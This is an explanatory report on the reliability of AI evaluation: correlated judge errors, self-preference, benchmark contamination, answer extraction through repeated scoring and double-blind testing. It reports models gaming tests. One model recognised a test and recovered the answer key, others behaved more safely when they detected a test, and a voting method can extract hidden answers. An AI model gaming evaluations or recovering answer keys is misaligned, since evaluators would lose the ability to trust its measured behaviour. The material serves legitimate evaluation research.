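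On one leaderboard, with 71 models, when both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On the other, with 349 models and more options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. In the strangest case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two.

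Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. But accurate models also shared more errors than weak ones did, even when their companies and designs differed.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

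The expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies would reach. On two-choice questions, two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82%. If two models with that accuracy agree on 91% instead, their similarity is 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. This equals r when the error rates are equal, as they are here. The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

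Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of about the same accuracy from different developers and found that the better models were more alike. Faulty answer keys could explain part of this, because two good models that agree on the correct answer will both be marked wrong. Question difficulty seems to explain little, since similarity was only slightly higher on hard questions. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current models.

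The same researchers tested whether similarity affects a judge's marks. Nine models marked written answers by 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for the models' actual accuracy, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. For instance, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model scored 41%. The study is observational, so it doesn't prove that similarity caused the higher marks.

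### Judges that favour their own work, and their students' work

A judge and the AI it checks are most closely related when they are the same model. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own output above work that is as good or better. Goel and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 that found it in language models, and newer models still show it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on six models that the research group Epoch AI tested on tasks from its own work. People graded the results by hand, and no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, yet the models preferred their own output to better human work.

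A model may prefer its own reports because it grades them by the same standard it used to write them. If it could see why the human version was better, it might have written something more like it. Epoch could detect the preference only because people had judged the reports' quality separately.

Using a different model as the judge avoids self-preference in the strict sense, but the model being judged may still have been trained on the judge's answers, since developers often train small models on answers written by large ones. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students against one another.

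Their leakage score measures how far a judge favours its own student compared with the other judge:

leakage = (win rate from own judge − average win rate from both judges) ÷ average win rate from both judges

The published score averages this over the two students. If each judge picks its own student 62% of the time and the other judge's student 38% of the time, the score is 24%. GPT-4o and Gemini scored 23.6% with students based on a Mistral model. GPT-4o and Llama scored about zero. That could mean neither favoured its student, but the score cancels out any bias the two judges share, so a low score doesn't prove they were fair.

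For the GPT and Gemini pairing, the researchers also varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers.

| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

A preference can therefore pass through an intermediate model almost intact. The judges could not reliably pick out their own students' answers when asked, so questioning a judge about conflicts of interest would not reveal the problem. A small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82% of the time. Much of the preference seems to come from style and formatting. When another model rewrote the answers to remove either one, leakage between the GPT and Gemini judges fell from 17.5%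 to between 9% and 10%. Leakage was lowest on mathematical questions with definite answers.

### One family on both sides of the test

Dependence can also come from the reference labels. Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, tested automated systems that assess job interviews and either recommend a candidate, reject them or defer the decision. GPT-5.4-mini wrote all 540 interview responses, and models from the same family produced most of the reference labels for what each response showed about the candidate.

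In the final test, one system disagreed with the reference labels on only 4.5% of the decisions it made. This is not a true error rate, because the labels themselves may be wrong. If the model family tends to mistake confident language for evidence of skill, it may write a vague but confident response and then label it as good evidence. A system that makes the same mistake will agree with the label, and a careful human interviewer who objects will appear to be wrong. Alsayed calls the labels provisional and says they don't establish correctness.

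Alsayed added two safeguards. The first was a program that checked whether the evidence quoted by the system appeared in the candidate's response, which it did in 608 of 648 assessments. This check catches invented quotations, but not real ones that fail to support the conclusion. The second safeguard compared decisions on three differently worded versions of the same response and deferred all three unless they matched. In the final test, it deferred 11 more decisions, 10 of which had agreed with the reference. Because the reference also came from AI, we can't tell whether those 10 decisions were sound or were shared mistakes.

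### How much the remedies help

The most obvious remedy is to use a judge from another developer, and Kim and colleagues' data suggest how much this helps. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a company raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by another 8. Avoiding both is worthwhile, but the average pair still agreed 42% of the time, more than three times the rate for random choices.

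Varying the method takes less effort, because the same model can redo the work with new instructions. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested this on 224 programming problems with twelve models, five programming languages and three styles of instruction, one of which asked for unconventional solutions. They measured the gain from majority voting as a percentage of the gain expected if errors were independent.

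| What varied among the three programs | Share of the gain when it was the same | Share of the gain when it differed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of instruction | 41% | 44% |

Changing the model made the most difference, but even mixed groups got less than half of the expected gain. Changing the instructions had almost no effect. The overlap was also greatest on unusual inputs, such as the largest permitted values, where a second opinion would be most useful. Carro and colleagues' panels likewise did better with several models than with copies of one.

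Li and colleagues tried to correct the judge itself, GPT-4. They took pairs of answers that people had already compared, in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4, and measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose its student's answer than wrongly rejected it. The gap was 17.8 points at first. It was 18.3 after they changed the instructions, 18.7 after they rewrote the answers, and 15.6 with step-by-step reasoning. The only large reduction, to 7.3, came from estimating the bias on a separate set of examples and adjusting the scores.

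A set of human-labelled examples can correct a judge's totals in the same way. Suppose that, on the labelled examples, a judge accepts 95% of a model's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. If it then accepts 85% of a new batch, the model's true accuracy is about 71%, because 0.95 × 0.71 + 0.60 × 0.29 is roughly 0.85. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pair of judge and model separately, since a judge may be far more lenient with one model than another. But the correction applies only to the total. The judge still accepts the same wrong answers, and the correction doesn't identify them.

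An executable check, which runs a program instead of asking a model for its judgment, can expose an error even when every model makes it. In the geometry example, a short program can measure the distance from the centre of the proposed circle to each of the three points and check whether they fit.

However, someone has to think of testing three points that lie almost in a line. The shared fault in Ron and colleagues' experiment affected about 419 inputs in a million, so 200 random tests would have had only an 8% chance of triggering it. Knight and Leveson cite an earlier study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused programs to fail together. They suggest that people who write tests overlook the same cases as people who write programs, and an AI asked to write the tests may overlook them too.

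Nogueira and colleagues reduced this risk by dividing the work. An AI model that was not among those tested wrote programs to generate inputs, including extreme ones, and solutions written by people supplied the correct outputs. This model could still fail to produce an input that would reveal an error, but its misunderstandings could not affect which outputs counted as correct.

### When the more different judge is also weaker

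If the best models make increasingly similar mistakes, an organisation that wants a judge whose mistakes differ from the AI's may have to accept a less capable one. The formula shows what the organisation gains and loses by doing so. In the table below, the AI is wrong on 10% of two-choice questions, and the judge again answers each question separately and accepts the AI's answer when the two agree.

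| Judge's own error rate | Correlation with the AI's errors | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Worth of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | 64% | 96% | 1.5 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 44% | 83% | 1.9 |
| 30% | 0.2 | 57% | 73% | 1.3 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 69% | 63% | 0.9 |
| 50% (a coin toss) | 0 | 50% | 50% | 1 |

A judge that is wrong twice as often as the AI can still be a better check than a stronger judge if its errors overlap much less with the AI's. If the AI gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, the weaker judge catches 56 of those errors and the stronger judge catches 36. But the weaker judge also objects to 156 right answers, compared with 36 for the stronger judge, and somebody has to deal with those objections. If the judge is wrong 40% of the time, it agrees with the AI more often when the AI is wrong than when the AI is right.

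The coin toss is uncorrelated with the AI and catches more wrong answers than the strong judge does, but it is worthless because it rejects right answers as often as wrong ones. Low correlation is therefore a poor reason to choose a judge unless the judge is also reasonably accurate.

An organisation that replaced a strong model with a weaker one for the sake of variety could get worse results. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, groups of five programs from a single model gained little from voting, but after the vote they still passed every test 94% of the time, compared with 91% for mixed groups. This is probably because strong models supplied more of the single-model groups, since more of their programs survived the initial screening. Kim and colleagues also found that judges underrate models more accurate than themselves, because they mark a right answer wrong whenever their own answer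 is mistaken.

Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones that had already specialised in the task. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the small models' 79.2%. They gained most on tasks where the large and small models had initially made different mistakes. A small model can therefore contribute knowledge that a larger one lacks, if it is good at the task.

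To choose between judges, an organisation needs to know how often each one accepts this particular AI's wrong answers. With 100 known errors, it could probably tell a judge that accepts 64% of them from one that accepts 44%. As errors become rarer, collecting enough of them gets harder. If two checkers are each wrong once in a million cases and their errors are unrelated, both would be wrong on the same case once in a trillion, which is too rare for any practical test to confirm. Butler and Finelli made this argument about life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluding that experiments at that level of reliability cannot justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

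## What does a test score mean if the AI has seen the test or its answers?

Organisations compare judges, and AI models generally, by testing them on questions whose answers the evaluators already know. A right answer is evidence of ability only if the model had to work it out. A test can leak in four ways:

- The model's training data may contain the questions, with or without the answers.
- A model with web access may find the answers online during the test.
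- Developers who submit many versions to the same test may learn about its answers from the scores alone.
- The model may recognise that a test is under way and behave differently than it would in real use.

Leaked questions and answers mostly inflate scores on tests of ability. Recognising a test matters most when evaluators are measuring behaviour, because the model usually knows what good behaviour looks like and can show it without having seen the answers.

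### Test questions in the training data

Test questions can end up in training data without anyone cheating. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, lists three ways this happens: web pages quote the questions, people build artificial training problems from them, and public datasets include the test portion.

Let p be the share of such problems that a model can really solve, and c the share of test items whose answers it has memorised. If the memorised items are as hard as the rest, then

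expected score = p + c × (1 − p)

A model that can solve 90% of the problems on a test scores 91% if it has memorised a tenth of the answers, while one that can solve only 20% scores 28%. The same leak therefore helps weak models more and makes them look closer to strong ones.

Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training data for runs of text that match the test. The K2-Horizon team searched for any eight consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) from a test question, extended each match as far as it went, and removed documents that matched closely enough. They found little contamination, but their method can't find a question that someone has paraphrased or translated.

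A search for leaked test items also misses any data that nobody thinks to search. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a logic test in which 175 of 450 items shared a 13-token run with the training data. The test and some of the training problems came from the same pool, but the researchers' script skipped that pool because they had assumed it was only for evaluation. Removing the shared items changed the scores of the model versions they were comparing by between 0.7 and 22.2 percentage points. A 22.2-point change implies that the version's scores on leaked and clean items differed by about 57 points. Because the effect varied so much between versions, the leak could have made the wrong one look best.

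Outsiders seldom have the training data, so they need other methods. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several of these.

| Method | Sign of contamination | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | Test items appear in the training data | Paraphrases, translations and unsearched data |
| Canary string (a unique code in every test file) | The model can reproduce the code | Copies of the questions without the code |
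| Order test | The model finds the published order of the questions more predictable than shuffled orders | Questions it met singly or in another order |
| Parallel test | The model does better on the old test than on new questions of the same kind | Small leaks, and training on close imitations that helps with both |
| Dated items | The model does better on items published before its training ended than on later ones | Later items that copy older ones |

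Canary strings also help developers filter test files out of training data. But a filter that removes every file containing the string will miss a forum post that quotes ten of the questions without it, and a model trained on that post will know those questions but not the string. A model can also learn the string from an article about canary strings without having seen any of the questions.

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) devised the order test in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*. If a test file's questions are in no particular order, a model that has never seen the file should predict the published order no better than any other. The published order would then be more predictable than all of 999 random shuffles only about one time in a thousand. The test therefore rarely flags a model that hasn't seen the file, though it may miss one that has. Tests of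 whether a model has seen a single item are less reliable. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that flawed evaluations have held back work on these single-item tests, and that it is often unclear what counts as having seen a text.

### New questions of the same kind

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) used a parallel test to check scores on GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems. People wrote 1,205 new problems without help from AI. The researchers matched these to the old ones on how often people solved them, how many steps they required and how large the answers were.

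Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on the old ones, while the best models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to generate the old questions word for word tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that they had partly memorised those questions. All the models could still solve many problems they had never seen, so contamination had inflated their scores but didn't account for most of them. The method can't detect small leaks, because chance alone could produce a two-point gap for a model that gets about 90% right on both sets.

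A lower score on new questions may also mean that the new questions are harder. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt a famous image-recognition test, and models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new version. But the models that did best on the old images also did best on the new ones, and the researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Comparing scores on old and recent exam questions has the same weakness, because the questions can get harder from year to year.

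When an AI has trained on a test's questions, a second set that the developer doesn't have can still give a meaningful score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 at first stated that the company had trained the model only on the public training portion of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual puzzles. Anthropic then corrected this to say that the training had also included the public test portion. The reported scores were still meaningful because they came from a semi-private set that was not in the training data.

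Without such a set, a developer can do little more than give a warning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, reports a score of 99.79% on a 2025 mathematics competition and says contamination may have inflated it. Nobody can tell from the score by how much. *M-GATE* (2026) notes that developers can sometimes detect contamination afterwards but can't undo it, which is one reason some evaluators keep their tests secret.

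### Answers found during the test

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions that require a model to search the web for obscure facts. A model may come across the answers during the test, even if its training data contained none of them.

After publishing its results for Opus 4.6, Anthropic improved its method of detecting leaks and found that the model had solved 11 problems in its highest-scoring run in an unintended way. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026), by Russell Coleman of Anthropic, describes the cases. In most of them, the model found answers that had already appeared on web pages, but in two it inferred that it was being tested, identified the test and recovered the answer key.

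Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaks and reran the 11 problems. The model still solved eight of them, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. If the company had marked all 11 wrong, the score would have been 85.94%.

The small correction shows that the leaks Anthropic found contributed little to the score, and that the model could solve most of those problems without them. It doesn't show how many leaks remain, since the earlier method missed all 11. It also reveals little about the two unusual cases, because a score counts right answers however the model gets them and would barely change even if the model had looked for the answer key a dozen times. Two cases in one run are too few to estimate how often this model would look for the answer key again, let alone how often a more capable one would.

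On another test, Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocks a list of websites, has Claude Sonnet 4.5 read every transcript for signs of a leak, and has people review the transcripts that Sonnet flags. The reviewers remove false alarms but can't find leaks that Sonnet missed. A later version of the process found three more cases, and the score fell from 53.1% to 53.0%.

### What repeated scoring gives away

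Suppose an evaluator publishes n yes-or-no questions, keeps the answers secret and returns only a score for each submission. A developer who knows nothing about the subject can still learn about the answers:

1. Submit k sets of random answers and note the scores.
2. Reverse every answer in each set that scored below 50%.
3. For each question, choose the answer that most of the sets now give, and submit the result.

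A random set usually scores a little above or below 50%, by an amount proportional to 1/√n. After the reversals, every set is slightly better than chance, so on each question it leans towards the right answer by about 1/√n. Across k sets these leanings add up to k/√n, while the random disagreement among the sets grows only as √k. The final score exceeds 50% by an amount on the order of their ratio, √(k/n).

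The gain from this method is about a third of √(k/n), as long as k is well below n. With 1,000 questions and 100 random sets, √(k/n) is 0.32, so the final submission should score about 60%. The table compares this with keeping the best of the random sets.

| Random sets submitted (1,000 questions) | Typical score of the best set | Typical score of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% |
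| 1,000 | 55% | 79% |

Each of these submissions has an expected score of 50% on new questions. Picking the best set inflates the score slowly because it uses only one of the k results. The vote uses all of them and is *adaptive*, meaning that the final submission depends on the earlier scores.

Developers can do a milder version of this without meaning to, whenever they keep only the changes that raise a benchmark score. They can also choose the best of many attempts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers, in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

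Evaluators can limit the leak by giving out less information. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed one way in *The reusable holdout*. The developer has training data, and the evaluator has a secret set of similar data, the holdout. Each time the developer asks how well something works, the evaluator compares the results on the two sets. If they are close, the evaluator returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more than a threshold, the evaluator returns the holdout result with random noise added. After giving a fixed number of these noisy answers, the evaluator stops answering questions altogether.

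The researchers demonstrated this on data with random labels, where no method can have a true accuracy above 50%. Repeatedly using an ordinary holdout produced a reported accuracy of over 63%, while the reusable holdout gave a valid estimate.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler rule for public competitions. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by a set step, and otherwise repeats the old one. In the example with 1,000 questions, suppose the step is 3 points and the first random set of answers scores 50%. Only about 3 in 100 random sets would reach 53%. After that, the next new score would have to be 56%, which fewer than one in 10,000 random sets would reach. The developer would therefore learn about two scores from 100 submissions, far too few for the vote to work. In Blum and Hardt's analysis, the possible error depends on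 the logarithm of k, which grows much more slowly than √k. The drawback is that an honest developer whose model improves by 2 points sees no change.

In practice, repeated scoring has done less damage than the theory allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 competitions on the website Kaggle and found little evidence of substantial overfitting from reuse of the test data. But most competitors aren't trying to extract the answers. An AI agent told to raise a score could make thousands of submissions and might discover something like the voting method by itself.

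### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. An AI model that can tell when it is being tested, an ability called *evaluation awareness*, could behave similarly, whether or not anyone designed it to.

Suppose a model takes some harmful action in 2% of real cases but never when it recognises a test. If evaluators ran 200 tests and the model recognised none of them, the evaluators would have a 98% chance of seeing the action at least once. If it recognised 80% of the tests, only 40 could reveal the action, and the chance would fall to 55%. If it recognised 95%, the chance would be 18%.

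Researchers have tried to measure awareness by reading what models write, by asking them, and by examining their internal calculations. The results often disagree. Before the release of Opus 4.6, the UK AI Security Institute compared it with Opus 4.5:

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being tested, without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Recognised a single test conversation when asked | 12.5% | 45.5% |
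| Picked out the test from a pair of conversations | 72% | 80% |

A developer who looked only at unprompted remarks would have concluded that awareness had fallen. The rate of such remarks also depends on the test. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for misalignment, saw so many in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it gave no formal assessment. It believed its results would provide little evidence either way without substantial further experiments.

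When asked directly, models can tell tests from real use better than chance. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models sort 746 records of conversations and agent work into tests and real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. Among the closed models, the newest from each company did best.

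Those scores depend on how researchers ask. Using one fixed set of questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08, which is more than half the gap between the best and worst models. The scores also depend on the choice of examples. Every model in one comparison rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, so a different mixture of examples could change the ranking. Asking may also lead a model to consider a possibility it otherwise wouldn't have. The method also relies on honest answers, but an AI may hide a distinction it can make, as Mahran's theorem shows.

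Some models may recognise only the format of a test. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues tested 37 open models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), and 24 did better than chance at telling tests from real requests. They then used prompts in which some real requests looked like exam questions and some test questions looked like casual chat. On these, one Gemma model's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508, about the same as guessing, and the best model scored 0.622. A model that reacts only to format could still behave differently in tests, but evaluators could prevent this by changing the format.

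A model's internal activity might reveal an awareness of being tested that the model doesn't mention. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a pattern of internal activity in six open models that distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones. But the pattern's strength on a given prompt was almost unrelated to whether the model mentioned being tested. The correlation was below 0.19 in every model, and in four it was no higher than for a random pattern.

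That leaves open which measure is wrong, because nobody knows what the model recognised on each prompt. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried to build a case where the answer was known. They trained a Qwen model to add the sign § to its reply whenever it believed it was being tested, and not to mention this in its reasoning. They then looked for the belief in the model's internal activity from before the sign appeared, using three families of methods that weren't given the sign's meaning. None consistently beat chance.

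The sign is an imperfect guide to whether the model is aware of being tested. When the researchers told the model that it belonged to the family that uses the sign, the sign appeared in 99.7% of replies to a general-knowledge exam and 14.8% of replies to ordinary users, but in only 5% of replies to the harmful requests in a standard safety test. Either the model rarely recognises that kind of test, or it learned to mark exam questions rather than tests in general.

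### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

A model's awareness that it is being tested matters to evaluators only if it changes the model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reviews Anthropic's results on how often Claude Mythos 5.2 recognises tests. In 43% of audit transcripts, an automated review of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

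The simplest experiment is to tell a model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, so its low rates on obvious traps may not carry over to other work.

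Results for older open models are harder to interpret. When Nayan and colleagues told 35 models that a grader would assess the reply, the models' average rate of compliance with harmful requests fell from 18.0% to 13.2%. But telling the models that the situation was real lowered the rate to 12.2%. The models may have become more careful because the wording made the stakes seem higher, whether or not they thought they were being tested.

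In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI studied how AI agents respond when they meet a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models they compared did worse in safety tests than in similar real work, which is the opposite of the gap evaluators usually fear.

Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. An agent might, for example, ignore a warning because it thinks the test is about finishing the task. The effect of suggesting a purpose could help explain peralice's result, since the added line hinted at what the benchmark measured. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar pattern in a Qwen model,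 which complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of ability than when it treated them as a test of its limits.

Other researchers edit the model's reasoning or internal activity. According to Donnelly and colleagues, a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues found that adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open models. In other work, models that made such remarks often behaved more safely. Both findings could be true, because an obviously artificial scenario might prompt both the remarks and the safer behavior.

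A model may still recognize a test after it stops saying so. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied models that had learned to use a certain programming feature more often in tests than in real use. After the researchers suppressed every detectable remark about testing, the difference in how often the models used the feature was still 7 percentage points in one model and 65 in another. Finding no change in behavior after removing such remarks therefore doesn't establish that awareness of being tested is harmless.

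*Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing one internal signal associated with testing moderately increased misaligned behaviour in Opus 4.6. The rate rose above that of Opus 4.5 but stayed below that of Sonnet 4.5. Random changes of the same kind had much smaller effects, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the increase. The signal might still represent something besides awareness of being tested, such as caution about suspicious requests.

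Models can also learn how tests work during training, without seeing the specific questions. Donnelly and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models that knew how evaluations are designed scored as safer, even when they didn't mention being tested. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) proposes removing details of specific tests and oversight methods from the training data of potentially dangerous models. Cam acknowledges that the case for this rests heavily on intuition and conceptual argument. A capable model might also work out that a scenario is artificial from the scenario itself.

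A developer can compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in similar real work, as Hsu and Arnesen did, without having to decide what the model believes. But a new model has no real work to compare with. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a partial substitute, in which the company removes identifying details from past conversations with real users and has the new model continue them. Neither method is likely to reveal a harmful act that a model commits once in a million conversations, unless the developer can examine millions of them.

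## How can evaluators keep their tests secret and their judgment their own?

To test a commercial model on secret questions, the questions and the model have to be on the same computer. If the evaluator sends the questions through the developer's online service, they arrive on the developer's machines as readable text and may end up in training data. If the developer instead sends the evaluator the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, the evaluator could leak something that cost many millions of dollars to produce.

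Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem, because the evaluator and the developer each need something that the other has good reason to hide. For example, evaluators tested OpenAI's o3 model only on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI puzzles, because OpenAI could have seen any fully secret puzzles they sent to the model.

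A developer can promise by contract not to keep the questions, but the evaluator can't check that the promise is kept, and even an honest developer might copy the questions into a training set by accident. The problem doesn't arise with models whose weights are public, since evaluators can run those on their own machines. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading proprietary model's weights to protect a benchmark.

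### A test inside a sealed computer

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot in which neither side had to reveal its secret. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the test, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller and older models. Two organisations evaluated it. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used prompts from MLCommons, which produces AI benchmarks. These prompts covered hazards such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

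The test took place in an *enclave*, a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory with a key that never leaves the chip. The company that owns the computer can switch the enclave off but can't read what is inside. OpenMined, a non-profit, supplied the software that coordinated the two sides. An evaluation of this kind runs as follows:

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares its prompts and the code that analyses the responses.
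2. One of them starts an enclave on a cloud service. This party can shut it down but has no other special powers.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed report on the software it is running, and checks the report.
4. If the two sides' code has to fit together closely, each can upload a mock version of its model or test for the other to practise on.
5. Each side uploads its real material over an encrypted connection.
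6. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the approved code and sends the results to whichever side they have agreed on.

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the two sides could see the following:

| | Google DeepMind | The evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | No |
| Prompts | No | Yes |
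| Model's responses | No | Yes |

A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used only the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset. The 2026 pilot was the first to protect real secrets on both sides.

### What the signed report proves

The signed report in step 3 is called an *attestation*, and it works much like the login methods described earlier. The manufacturer burns a secret into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone check the chip's signature. As the enclave starts, it takes a digital fingerprint of each layer of its software. The evaluator sends a random number, and the chip signs a report containing that number, the fingerprints and a key for the encrypted connection.

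The random number is a challenge that shows the report is new. The connection key ties the report to the evaluator's connection, which is called channel binding. Without the key, a dishonest operator could pass on a real enclave's report while sending the evaluator's prompts to an ordinary computer.

If everything matches, the evaluator knows that a genuine chip is running software with a particular fingerprint. The software could still be unsafe, since a program that sent every prompt to a third party would have a fingerprint too. Somebody has to read the source code, build the program from it and confirm that its fingerprint matches the one in the report.

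This is awkward when the code itself is secret. Trask and colleagues' solution lets each side black out parts of its code, as long as those parts use only operations from an approved list. The list could include adding two grids of numbers, for example, but not any operation that can send data out of the enclave. Each side can then be fairly confident that the other's hidden code won't leak its secrets, without knowing exactly what that code does.

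### What the evaluators still had to trust

Anyone who uses an enclave has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which wrote some of the chip's lowest-level software and vouches for its signature. In theory, the evaluator's prompts are safe unless the manufacturer and the cloud company work together to steal them.

The evaluators in the pilot had to trust Google more than this. The code that runs Gemini contains proprietary operations that nobody could put on an approved list, and replacing them would have been too much work. Trask and colleagues told AVERI, which accepted this. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get a matching fingerprint, because each build requires private signing keys. Google's own services also help sign and verify the attestation.

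Google therefore owned the model, ran the cloud service and helped to verify the enclave. Nothing suggests that anyone at Google tried to see the prompts. The pilot probably protected the prompts well against accidents, such as an automatic log that later ends up in training data. But if Google had deliberately tried to read the prompts, some of the safeguards would have depended on Google itself.

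The encryption slows the computer by less than 5%, so Trask and colleagues see legal agreements and code review as the main obstacles to wider use. Size is also a problem, because the pilot used a single graphics processor, while the largest models need many machines and the method would have to protect the connections between them.

### What the model can still see

In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patient nor the doctor knows who is getting the real drug. A double-blind AI evaluation hides the questions from the developer and the weights from the evaluator, but the model still has to read the questions. Encryption therefore can't stop it from recognising a test and behaving better than it would in real use, a problem discussed in the previous section.

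The signed report also doesn't show that customers will get the model that was tested. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer could submit a cautious version for testing and sell one that complies with more requests. To guard against this, the enclave could publish a fingerprint of the weights it tested. The developer would then have to show that its public service uses the same weights, perhaps by running that service in an enclave as well.

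Repeated scoring can also reveal answers, as in the previous section, even if no prompt leaks. The two sides therefore need to agree on how many tests to run and who receives the results.

### Publishing questions without their answers

Some tests are dangerous to publish because the answers would help people do harm. An answer key for a test about biological weapons, for example, could serve as a short manual. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing the questions in full but each answer only as a *hash*, a digital fingerprint that is easy to calculate from the answer but practically impossible to reverse. Developers can then hash a model's replies and compare them with the published hashes, which lets them test the model without sending it to anyone and lets the evaluator keep the answers secret.

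The person who compiles the test doesn't need to know the answers either. Each expert writes some questions and sends them to the compiler with hashed answers. The compiler sends the questions, without the hashes, to the other experts, who hash their own answers. A question goes into the test only if enough experts answer it and their hashes match. This is a form of blind second review, since no expert sees another's answer.

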